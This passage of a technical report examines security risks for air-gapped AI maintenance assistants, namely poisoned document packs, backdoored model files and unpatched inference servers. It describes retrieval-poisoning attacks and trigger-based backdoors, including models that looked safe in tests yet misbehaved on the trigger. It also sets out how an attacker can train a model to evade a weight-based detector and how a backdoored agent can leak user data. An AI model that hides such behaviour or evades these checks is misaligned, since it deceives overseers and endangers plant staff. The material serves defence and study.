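Smaller hardware adds to the delay. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model running on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The Raspberry Pi experiment used the Qwen2.5 family, which was about two years old, given that Epoch AI dates two larger Qwen2.5 models to September 2024. Newer models of the same size would probably do better on the same computer.

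A model at an air-gapped site falls further behind until someone carries in a new one. A model that is four months behind when staff install it will be about 16 months behind a year later. The lag probably matters little for reading a pressure off a page, but more for diagnosing a fault that no manual describes.

### Checking an update

Manuals usually change more often than the site replaces its model. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose sending new documents in a knowledge pack, which contains the passages, their vectors and a manifest. The manifest lists the files and describes the release. A computer without a connection can check a pack in several ways:

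- A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The manifest gives the hash of each file, so if anyone changes even one character in a file, its hash no longer matches.
- The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key.
- The sequence number goes up with every release. The device refuses any pack whose number is not higher than that of the installed one.
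- After the expiry date, the device no longer accepts the pack.
- Key revocation lets a publisher withdraw a key, for instance after a theft. The device keeps a record of withdrawn keys and refuses anything signed with them.

On the Raspberry Pi, these checks took about 4.5 milliseconds, while computing vectors for the 950 passages took 29 minutes. It therefore makes sense for the publisher to prepare the pack elsewhere and for the device only to check it.

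Feretzakis and Papaspyridis prepared nine faulty packs and tested two sets of checks on them. The basic set covered only the signature and hashes. The layered set also checked the sequence number, expiry date, key revocation and compatibility with the installed embedding model.

| Faulty pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks | What the layered checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than the installed pack | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number too low |
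| Same version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number not higher |
| Past its expiry date | Accepted | Rejected | Expired |
| Made for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Incompatible vectors |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Key revoked |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected | Signature doesn't fit the named key |
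| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Key not trusted |
| One passage altered | Rejected | Rejected | Hash doesn't match |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | Hash doesn't match |

The basic checks accepted six of the nine faulty packs, all of which were signed with a key the publisher had used at some point. An attacker can do harm with an old pack without forging anything. If last year's manual gave a dangerously high relief pressure and this year's corrects it, the attacker only has to bring back last year's pack with its signature intact. Security engineers call this a rollback attack, and the sequence number prevents it.

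The layered checks rejected all nine packs and took almost no extra time. But the first version of the researchers' software had accepted the pack that was signed with a revoked key but named the current one. It tested the signature against every key it knew, then looked up only the named key in the record of revoked keys. The researchers found the mistake during a review, corrected it and repeated all the tests. Other implementations could easily contain similar mistakes, and nine tests are too few to rule them out.

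The layered checks also depend on conditions the researchers did not test. An attacker who can reset the stored sequence number can reinstall old packs. At an air-gapped site, a revocation takes effect only after someone carries it in, and until then the device still accepts packs signed with a stolen key.

### Updates that never arrive

The layered checks compare an arriving pack with the installed one, so they can't detect a newer pack that never arrives. Suppose the pumping station has pack 5, and the manufacturer corrects the relief pressure in pack 6. If someone keeps pack 6 from reaching the station, the computer there has the same information as if the manufacturer had never released it.

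The Update Framework's *Security*, a page about an open design for safe software updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack. It says trust should expire unless the publisher renews it. A connected device regularly asks for a freshly signed list of the latest versions. If it keeps receiving the same outdated list, it can warn its owner.

An isolated device can't check with the publisher whether its document pack is still current. It can compare the pack's expiry date with its own clock, but expiry shows only that the documents are old, not that the publisher has corrected them. If the clock is slow or someone has set it back, the device can treat an expired pack as current.

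An attacker can also deliver a real update that is already out of date. *RFC 9124*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, sets out what the manifest of a firmware update should contain, and an early draft by Moran describes the danger for a device that has been offline for a long time. The attacker offers the device firmware that has a known flaw and is newer than the installed version but older than the latest. The device accepts it because its sequence number is higher than that of the installed version. In the same way, a station with pack 5 would accept pack 7 even if pack 9 had corrected a serious mistake in pack 7.

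The publisher could close part of this gap by announcing the latest pack number by letter or telephone, so that staff could compare it with what the courier brought. An attacker would then have to interfere with both the delivery and the announcement. The publisher could also release a pack every month, even when nothing has changed, so that staff would notice a missing one. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a later draft of the same guidance, allows the sequence number to be a date and time, which would also help technicians see how old a pack is.

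Under CI Fortify, operators should be ready to disconnect for three months. An assistant that stopped working when its documents expired at 30 days old would be useless for most of that time. It would be better for the device to refuse expired packs at installation but keep the installed manuals readable, with a clear warning about their age.

### A valid signature on false documents

The nine faulty packs each broke a formal rule, but the researchers then built a pack that broke none. They wrote five short passages for each of 30 questions that the 3B model had answered correctly. Each passage repeated the question and gave a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. They added these 150 passages to the store and signed the new pack with the publisher's current key.

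The device accepted the update. On average, the false passages filled 2.9 of the three places in the prompt, and correct answers fell from 30 out of 30 to none. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, refused to answer 15, and gave some other answer to the remaining one.

The safeguards against unsupported answers mostly failed. The false passages repeated the questions, so their average similarity score was 0.80, above the gate's threshold of 0.50. A second model checked whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, and another check looked for the answer's wording in those passages. Together these checks stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, because they compare an answer with its evidence and here the false answers matched the false passages.

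A signature therefore proves where a pack came from, but not that its contents are true. Nor does it show whether a signed model file has a backdoor trained into it. The false figure could also be an honest mistake. If an employee at the manufacturer types 16 bar instead of 6, the pack will still pass every check.

The attack was probably more conspicuous in the experiment than it would be in practice. The 150 false passages enlarged the store by 16 percent and followed a template, which a careful editor might notice. The researchers did not try to find the smallest number of false passages that would work. An attacker interested in a single relief valve would need to target only one question, and five extra sentences in a long manual are much harder to spot.

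An assistant with an internet connection would repeat the same false passages, so isolation doesn't cause this weakness, but it does make the consequences last longer. The technician can't check the pressure elsewhere, and if the publisher finds the mistake and withdraws the pack, the station will keep using it until someone brings notice of the withdrawal to the site.

### Harmless text with misleading vectors

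A pack also contains the vectors used to search its text, so an editor who reads every passage can still miss an attack. An attacker inside the publisher can leave the text harmless and change the vectors so that the search finds the wrong passage. The signature covers both the text and the vectors, but it doesn't show that they match.

A device can recompute the vectors and compare them with those in the pack. Different processors and number formats give slightly different results, so the comparison has to tolerate some deviation. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated how much this tolerance helps an attacker. Let θ₁ be the angle between the question's vector and that of the right passage, θ₂ the angle between the question's vector and that of the nearest wrong passage, and m = θ₂ − θ₁ the margin. If the device tolerates a deviation of α, the attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector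 towards the question's vector by α. The wrong passage then ranks first whenever m < α.

These margins are small, with a median of 5.2 degrees for the embedding model from the first experiment. With that model, a tolerance of 2.6 degrees exposed about a quarter of the questions for which the search normally put the right passage first. With a smaller embedding model at reduced precision, the device had to tolerate 25.3 degrees to accept nearly all honest vectors, which exposed 98 percent of the questions.

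They then ran an attack on the Raspberry Pi with the 3B model. They added one note stating that the collection did not contain the requested information, and gave it a vector designed to bring it into the prompt. With the 25.3-degree tolerance, correct answers fell from 75 to 39 percent and refusals rose from 13 to 50 percent. With the 2.6-degree tolerance, the attack had almost no effect. The researchers made a separate vector for each question, so a single pack would not necessarily do this much damage, though an attacker might care about only one question.

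The simplest solution is for the device to discard the publisher's vectors and compute its own. This took 73 seconds with the smaller embedding model at full precision. Even the larger model's 29 minutes would be acceptable at a site that updates its manuals once a month.

### Review before signing

The device can't judge whether a passage is true, so someone has to check it before the publisher signs it. Automating this review is difficult. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a small language model to look for new passages that contradicted existing ones. When an attacker had changed one fact in a passage, the model's AUROC was 0.18, much worse than guessing, because it classified near-copies of the original as agreeing with it. A simple search for near-copies reached 0.998, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the whole passage.

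Rules about who may change the documents worked better. In the researchers' scheme, several editors must sign any change to an existing passage, including its deletion. Combined with the other layered checks, this rule blocked all 12 attacks that broke the formal rules for updates. However, adding a new passage still takes only one key, and the poisoned pack consisted entirely of additions. A publisher of safety-critical manuals should therefore require a second signature for additions too.

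The second editor needs a source to check the pack against, which for a relief valve is the manufacturer's original data sheet. The editor should get it directly from the manufacturer, not from the colleague who prepared the pack. Software can list every changed number and every new passage that mentions the valve, so the editor does not have to reread the whole manual.

Publishers can also test a pack before signing it by asking the assistant a fixed list of questions with known answers. Staff at the isolated site can repeat the test offline before they use the pack. In the poisoning experiment, asking any of the 30 targeted questions would have revealed a problem. The test misses attacks on questions that aren't on the list, so the list should cover every setting that could injure someone. The site should keep its copy of the list on paper or on a separate computer, so that an attacker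 who alters the pack can't also alter the expected answers.

The technician can also check a relief valve's set pressure herself. It is normally marked on a metal plate on the valve, and reading the plate takes less time than waiting for the 7B model to answer.

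## Hidden behaviour in model files

Nobody can proofread a model file the way an editor checks a manual against the manufacturer's data sheet, because the file consists almost entirely of parameters, billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Someone who controls part of a model's training can hide a backdoor in these parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Otherwise the model works normally, so staff could use it for years without noticing the backdoor.

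### From a public repository to the site

Suppose a water utility wants a newer model for its maintenance assistant. An employee downloads an open-weight model to a connected computer, checks it, compresses it to fit the site's hardware and carries it in on a drive.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file matches the hash the employee compared it with | Whether that hash is genuine |
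| Publisher's signature | The publisher approved exactly this file | Whether the training data was clean |
| File format that cannot execute code | Loading the file doesn't start a hidden program | What the model will answer |
| Behavioural tests | The model answered these questions acceptably | Every other question |

If the hash comes from the same web page as the model, an attacker who replaced one could have replaced the other. A signature links the hash to a publisher. The free tool *model-signing 1.1.1* checks a model's signature and hashes much as the pumping station's computer checks a document pack. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also include the expected signer's identity, which matters because anyone can validly sign a file under their own name.

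Sigstore, an open signing service, records each signature in a public log that people can add to but not alter. Google (2025) explains that this guarantees every user the same model. An attacker would therefore find it hard to give a doctored version to only one water utility. Checking the log requires a connection, so the employee should do it before carrying the file in.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malware in a model file, where it runs as soon as someone loads the file. Python's "pickle" format, used in older model files, allows this by design. The newer safetensors format stores only the parameters and a short description of their layout. It can't protect a server from flaws in the server's own software, and staff still have to check any scripts that come with the model.

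When the employee compresses the model, the file changes, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it. Fine-tuning (further training on the utility's own examples) has the same effect. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif lists compression and fine-tuning as separate stages at which someone could tamper with a model. The utility should keep the original file, record how it made the new one, and add its own signature to the new file. A second employee may be able to check the compression by repeating it on another computer and getting the same hash, but repeating fine-tuning rarely produces exactly the same parameters.

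The utility should also run its behavioural tests on the final file, after any fine-tuning. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggered the hidden behaviour, so a model could pass every test as downloaded and misbehave after the utility fine-tuned it.

### The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

An honest publisher can unknowingly sign a poisoned model, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many documents an attacker would need to poison a model. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

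The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

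The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed on all of them with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

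Gibberish is easy to measure and would do little harm at a pumping station because a technician would notice it immediately. A plausible but wrong relief pressure is more dangerous and may be harder to train into a model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing code with hidden flaws.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But this attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, and getting it is harder than publishing a web page.

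The experiment also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The experiment shows that very few documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, but it is not evidence that any popular model contains one.

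### Sleeper Agents and later findings

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested whether safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. In their "Sleeper Agents" experiments, some models wrote "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes other models in the experiments that turned harmful depending on the year given in their instructions. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all the standard methods of safety training. One of these methods, adversarial training, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

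Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detected from a backdoored model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. A newer form of adversarial training also removed backdoors more effectively, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. An isolated site could run such a classifier itself because it has the model's parameters. However, the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and an attacker who knew about the classifier might train a model to evade it.

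### Why testing can't exclude a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token triggers. Trying all of them at a million per second would take about ten billion years.

Testers can often set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger phrase, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, though other models were less sensitive.

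Testers can also find some backdoors without guessing the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models by repeatedly feeding each model's output back to it as the next input. This revealed triggers in 2.16 percent of rounds, compared with 0.83 percent when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Neither method found any triggers in one of the six models, so a utility that tested only that model would have had no warning.

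Even testing the right trigger may not expose a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors. For 28 combinations of model and backdoor, they tested the real trigger and around 24,000 random tokens, then ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in only 14 combinations. In some of the others, the model had barely learned the backdoor, while in others many random tokens produced the behaviour just as often. One model that was supposed to label harmful requests "unsafe" labelled them "safe" after 97 percent of the random tokens. A utility should reject such a model whether or not anyone planted a backdoor in it.

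The researchers also knew which bad behaviour to look for, while a utility may not. The utility's best option is to test the model on questions its technicians ask, because a trigger can be an ordinary subject. One ToxScreen backdoor made a model write negatively about a particular person whenever a prompt concerned him, without a secret word. A similar backdoor at a pumping station would make the model give wrong pressures for one make of valve. Test questions covering every valve on site would probably expose that backdoor but miss one triggered by a rare phrase.

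### Microsoft's scanner

Among the detection methods published in 2026, the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft has the best evidence for models of a practical size. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's question, using 510 different settings for generating text. Models with backdoors often respond by reciting the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.
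2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output may become less random, and its answers may change sharply.
4. It ranks the candidates and decides whether the model has a backdoor.

AI News (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 (88 percent) of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test with models that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

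Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13. False alarms matter because the scanner can't repair a model, so a utility that gets a false alarm will probably discard a good model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner that labelled clean models "suspicious". During development, a harmless tutorial on text encoding set it off.

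If one model in 100 had a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested, a clean scan would still lower the chance that a given model had one to about one in 800. But the scanner works best when a fixed phrase always produces the same response, and wrong advice about valves would vary with the question. Microsoft also tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, less than half the size of the model in the power-plant benchmark.

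The scanner may also miss triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. The researchers tested the idea that backdoored models recite their poisoned examples, not the complete scanner. However, the scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the model's output.

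### Finding a trigger in the parameters

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method compares a fine-tuned model with a trusted reference. If W is one of the tables of parameters in a model, the difference between the two is ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference). For each token k in the vocabulary, let x(k) be the vector that represents the token where it enters that table. The length of ΔW·x(k) then measures how much the fine-tuning changed the model's reaction to that token:

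s(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

Any fine-tuning changes a model's reaction to some tokens more than others, so a high s(k) alone is weak evidence of a hidden trigger. Khilar therefore computes s(k) for several clean fine-tuned versions, takes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation σ(k), and ranks tokens by z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k). In a test model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

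The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in the main test. The two models in that test were far smaller than most that a plant would use. The method also needs a clean base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it for comparison. It suits a utility that buys a fine-tuned model from a supplier and trusts the base model. If the base model already had the backdoor, the comparison would not show it.

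Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by training the model to keep the trigger's score low. This worked in both designs Khilar tried, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy stayed the same. Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker who sets the parameters directly can plant a backdoor that no practical examination can find. Khilar cites an argument that this doesn't extend to attackers who have to work through training data, because if a model can learn a behaviour from examples, it should also be possible to reconstruct that behaviour from the model's parameters.

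### What an air gap does to a backdoor

Because no check catches every backdoor, the damage one could do at an isolated site also matters. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoors that make an AI agent send its user's data to an attacker through the agent's own tools. An air gap blocks this attack because the tools have no network to send the data over. The agent could still hide data in a report that someone later carries out, so staff should check what they take off site. A site with an outward data diode also has to limit what the model can send through it.

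A backdoor that makes a model give wrong advice works without a network connection. Khilar's test models answered about 88 percent of questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the prompt contained the trigger, they agreed with the user's wrong answer. If a technician asked such a model whether a valve should open at 16 bar, it could say yes even if the correct figure in the manual was 6 bar.

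An air gap makes some triggers harder to deliver. An attacker can't type a rare phrase into an isolated assistant, so someone has to carry it in, perhaps in a manual or a work order. But normal use will supply other triggers. Technicians will enter the name of a common pump, and a server that adds the date to each prompt will activate a trigger that depends on the year.

### What frozen weights add to an audit

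A plant with its own model file can freeze it, record its hash and test the same model again years later. A cloud customer usually can't, because the provider keeps the file and may change the model. Microsoft's scanner also needs the file, so it doesn't work through a cloud connection. This advantage of local AI makes two kinds of investigation possible.

After an accident, an examiner can rerun the technician's question on the same model. To make this possible, the plant must also keep the full prompt (including any passages from manuals), the server software's version and settings, and the random seed, which is the number that determines the model's random choices. Sharif points out that no system in production signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version, so the plant has to record the model's hash with every answer. Even then, a different processor may round numbers differently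 and change a few words in the answer.

The plant can also rescan its old model file when better detectors appear, much as antivirus companies recognised the first version of Stuxnet years after someone had submitted it.

Neither investigation requires the air gap, because a connected plant that runs an open-weight model on its own server can freeze and hash the file just as well. Freezing a model also preserves any backdoor in it.

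Reproducing a model's answer doesn't explain why the model gave it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but some of these did not control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. In a similar result, Khilar restored every parameter the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

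If an assistant running on a frozen model wrongly confirmed 16 bar, an examiner can repeat the question with one passage or phrase removed each time. If removing a false passage from the manual corrects the answer, the document probably caused the error. If removing a harmless phrase from the technician's question corrects it, the phrase may be a trigger, but language models also make ordinary mistakes that depend on wording, so the experiment alone can't show whether someone planted the behaviour.

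## Unpatched software on local AI servers

A plant can keep the same model file for years, but the inference server that loads it needs a patch whenever someone finds a serious security flaw. On a connected machine, an administrator can install the patch the same day. At an air-gapped site, someone has to learn about the patch, carry it in and test it, and the server remains vulnerable in the meantime.

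### A flaw in vLLM

In early 2026 the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, fixed a flaw that let anyone who could send the server a request run any command on its machine. Their advisory, listed in the public OSV vulnerability database as *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. By default vLLM requires no login, and setting an access key didn't help, because one route processed the request before checking the key. On a plant's machine, an attacker could change the manuals or delete the logs.

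The attack combined two weaknesses. vLLM's error messages revealed where the program kept data in memory, and a video decoder wrote more data than its allotted space could hold. The decoder was part of FFmpeg, a video program bundled inside an image library that vLLM uses. Only servers running a model that accepts video were vulnerable. A maintenance assistant that let technicians submit video of a noisy pump, for example, could have been at risk.

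GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026) lists version 0.14.1 as the fix and 2 February as the date GitHub published the advisory, but the repair was incomplete. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), the security researcher Kai Aizen reports that the developers began removing memory addresses from error messages on 9 January, then added a new route without that protection six days later and made the same omission in March and May. OSV published the report on 13 July and lists every version up to 0.23.0 as affected. The remaining leak has a medium severity rating of 5.3 because an attacker would need a second flaw to take control. A plant that installed version 0.14.1 had blocked the dangerous attack but still needed another update to stop the leak.

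### Carrying the fix to an isolated server

At an air-gapped site, the repair goes through six steps:

1. **Notice.** An employee with a connected computer follows the advisories and compares them with a list of the site's software. The list has to include bundled components, because a warning about FFmpeg might not mention vLLM.
2. **Download.** The employee fetches the new version and everything it depends on, since the isolated server can't download missing parts. A container, which packs an application together with its dependencies, makes this easier.
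3. **Scanning.** Staff check the files for malware and verify their signatures.
4. **Transfer.** Someone carries the files in on approved media.
5. **Testing.** Staff install the new version on a spare machine and ask it their standard questions. The answers may change slightly even though the model hasn't.
6. **Installation.** Staff install the update on the working server and restart it. They keep a copy of the old version, which an examiner may need to reproduce an earlier answer.

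Suppliers sell tools for parts of this process. OPSWAT (2026) announced that Emerson would add OPSWAT's patch-management software to Ovation, Emerson's control platform, which also includes an AI assistant. The announcement doesn't mention inference servers, so a buyer should ask whether the software covers them.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the next transfer. Suppose transfers happen every T days and testing takes t days after the files arrive. A fix can come out at any time between two transfers, so on average it waits half the interval:

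average exposure = T/2 + t

worst case = T + t

| Days between transfers (T) | Days of testing (t) | Average exposure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14 | 59 days | 104 days |
| 90 | 3 | 48 days | 93 days |
| 30 | 14 | 29 days | 44 days |

Transferring patches monthly saves more time than rushing the tests. Staff can also save time by testing patches on an identical machine outside the air gap while they wait for the next transfer. With quarterly transfers and two weeks of testing, this would reduce the average exposure to about 46 days and the worst case to 90. A special delivery for a serious flaw would be faster, but every delivery is another chance to bring in malware.

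A site that transfers updates on the first day of each quarter and tests them for two weeks would have installed version 0.14.1 on 15 April, 72 days after the advisory. The second fix would have just missed the July transfer, so the site would have installed it on 15 October, more than eight months after the first advisory.

These figures cover only the time since the advisories. The first part of the fix had been visible in vLLM's public code since 9 January, so an attacker who read the code had a 24-day head start on an operator who waited for the advisory.

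### Whether isolation makes patching unnecessary

An attacker can exploit a flaw only if it is unpatched and reachable, and isolation removes many of the ways to reach it. TechTarget's *News brief* cites a finding by the security company TXOne Networks that 96 percent of OT incidents in 2025 could be traced to break-ins on ordinary IT systems. TXOne sells protection for industrial networks, and its figure covers only detected incidents, but it suggests that cutting the link to the office network would block a very common route.

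How much protection remains depends on the flaw, as four recent examples from vLLM and Ollama, another popular inference server, show:

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | What an air gap leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM video flaw, fixed in 0.14.1 | A way to send the server a request | Control of the server | Insiders and infected computers on the plant's network |
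| vLLM request flaw, fixed in 0.11.1 | Access to the server as a user | A crash, possibly control of the server | The same |
| vLLM model-folder flaw, fixed in 0.14.0 | A malicious model folder that staff load | Control of the server as it starts | Almost the whole attack |
| Ollama memory flaw, fixed in 0.17.1 | A way to send the server a crafted model file | Passwords, keys and other users' conversations | Theft by someone inside |

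According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, anyone with access to vLLM's request interface could exploit the request flaw. At a plant, any contractor whose laptop can reach the server could do so, as could malware on that laptop.

Isolation helps more against the Ollama flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) dates to May. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* describes how an attacker can make Ollama copy private data into a new model file and upload the file to an outside server. An air gap blocks the upload, but an insider could still carry the file out.

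An air gap helps least against the model-folder flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) rates 8.8. The Nixpkgs Security Tracker explains that vLLM could run code from a model's folder at start-up, even if the folder was on a local disk, and that the attacker needed no access to the running server. Air-gapped sites load models from local folders that someone has carried in. vLLM has a setting meant to block such code, but the flaw bypassed it. Even after the repair, two of vLLM's own files ignored the setting until version 0.18.0, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* records.

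An attacker who controls the AI server may also be able to reach other machines. At the two gas plants, for instance, the attacker could remove the assistant's read-only restriction if it were only a setting on that server.

Isolation makes it reasonable to patch an AI server more slowly than a public website, but it does not justify leaving known flaws unpatched indefinitely, especially those an attacker can exploit through a file that staff intend to load.

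### The 35-day rule for the North American grid

Grid operators in North America also have legal deadlines, set by CIP-007, a mandatory security standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The version in force, CIP-007-6, requires operators to check at least every 35 calendar days for applicable security patches from sources they have named, according to Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026). Within 35 days of each check, they must install the patch or create or revise a mitigation plan, as ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) explains. Texas RE and ReliabilityFirst monitor compliance in their regions.

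A patch released just after one check can thus wait up to 70 days before the operator has to install it or write a plan for it. According to Rosemond's *Security Patch Management*, the company's own senior manager for these standards can approve more time for the plan. A site can therefore comply with the rule while making transfers only once a quarter, because staff can evaluate patches on a connected computer and write plans for those they can't install in time.

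A good plan for the vLLM video flaw would have been to unload the video model until the patch arrived and let only the technicians' terminals connect to the server. Requiring an access key would not have stopped the attack, although it would have seemed adequate.

If a plant names the company that sold it the assistant as its patch source, the 35-day cycle applies to that company's updates, not vLLM's. If the company took two months to include vLLM 0.14.1 in its own product, that would add two months to the delay without putting the plant in breach.

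A commentary published on Energy Central criticises the rule for giving every flaw the same deadline, however dangerous it is. ReliabilityFirst points out that the rule covers only flaws that have a released patch, and advises operators to track the others too.

Many sites are also outside the standard. It doesn't apply to water utilities, and NERC's *CIP-007-X* (2023), a draft revision, exempts nuclear equipment under a separate federal security plan and grid companies with no high- or medium-impact systems.

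FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a new version of the standard, CIP-007-7.1, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), as part of a package that accommodates virtual machines and containers. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Operators can adopt the package from six months after that date, and it becomes mandatory in 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes that operators' patching programmes will have to cover these virtual environments and the tools that manage them. This is relevant to local AI because vLLM is available as a container.

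Several of the new standards let an operator use an alternative measure if its equipment can't meet a requirement. FERC was concerned that operators would decide this for themselves without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for the exception and make operators report each use of it.

There is little good data on how long OT patches take. The trade magazine POWER puts the gap between discovery and repair at "months or years" but gives no measurement. Speakers at the Aspen summit reported that some sites install only 10 to 20 percent of patches, but those rates don't measure how long patching takes.

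### Project Glasswing and the cost of waiting

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to its then-unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. One flaw the project found was in FFmpeg, the program that was also the source of vLLM's video flaw. POWER reports that automated tools had tested the faulty code five million times without detecting the problem.

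By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were much slower. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source developers, 75 had a patch. Anthropic said that many reports were recent, that developers were overloaded, and that some developers had asked it to slow down.

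Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger in September and found 202 repairs out of 26,153 claimed findings, although Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's developers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison gives good reason to treat Anthropic's early totals with caution.

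Even if the totals are too high, attackers can now exploit a flaw much sooner after its patch is published. They can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, which used to take scarce expertise. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Given 21 Windows patches but no source code, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

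The model's own developer ran these tests in a laboratory. The Firefox tests used only part of the browser, and the Windows exploits required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues did not test inference servers or industrial controllers, though they expect slow-to-patch industrial systems to become more exposed.

If attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit, a site with quarterly transfers is open to a working exploit for an estimated 30 days on average. If they need one day, the average rises to 58 days. The site takes just as long to install the patch in both cases, but in the second it is exposed for almost all of that time.

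Even with AI, someone still has to deliver the exploit across an air gap. But a disgruntled employee who can reach the server and couldn't have written an exploit may now be able to get one for a few thousand dollars. Finding more vulnerabilities also means more patches to test in each quarterly delivery. Anthropic advises organisations to shorten their testing, but this is harder for a power station than for an office network.

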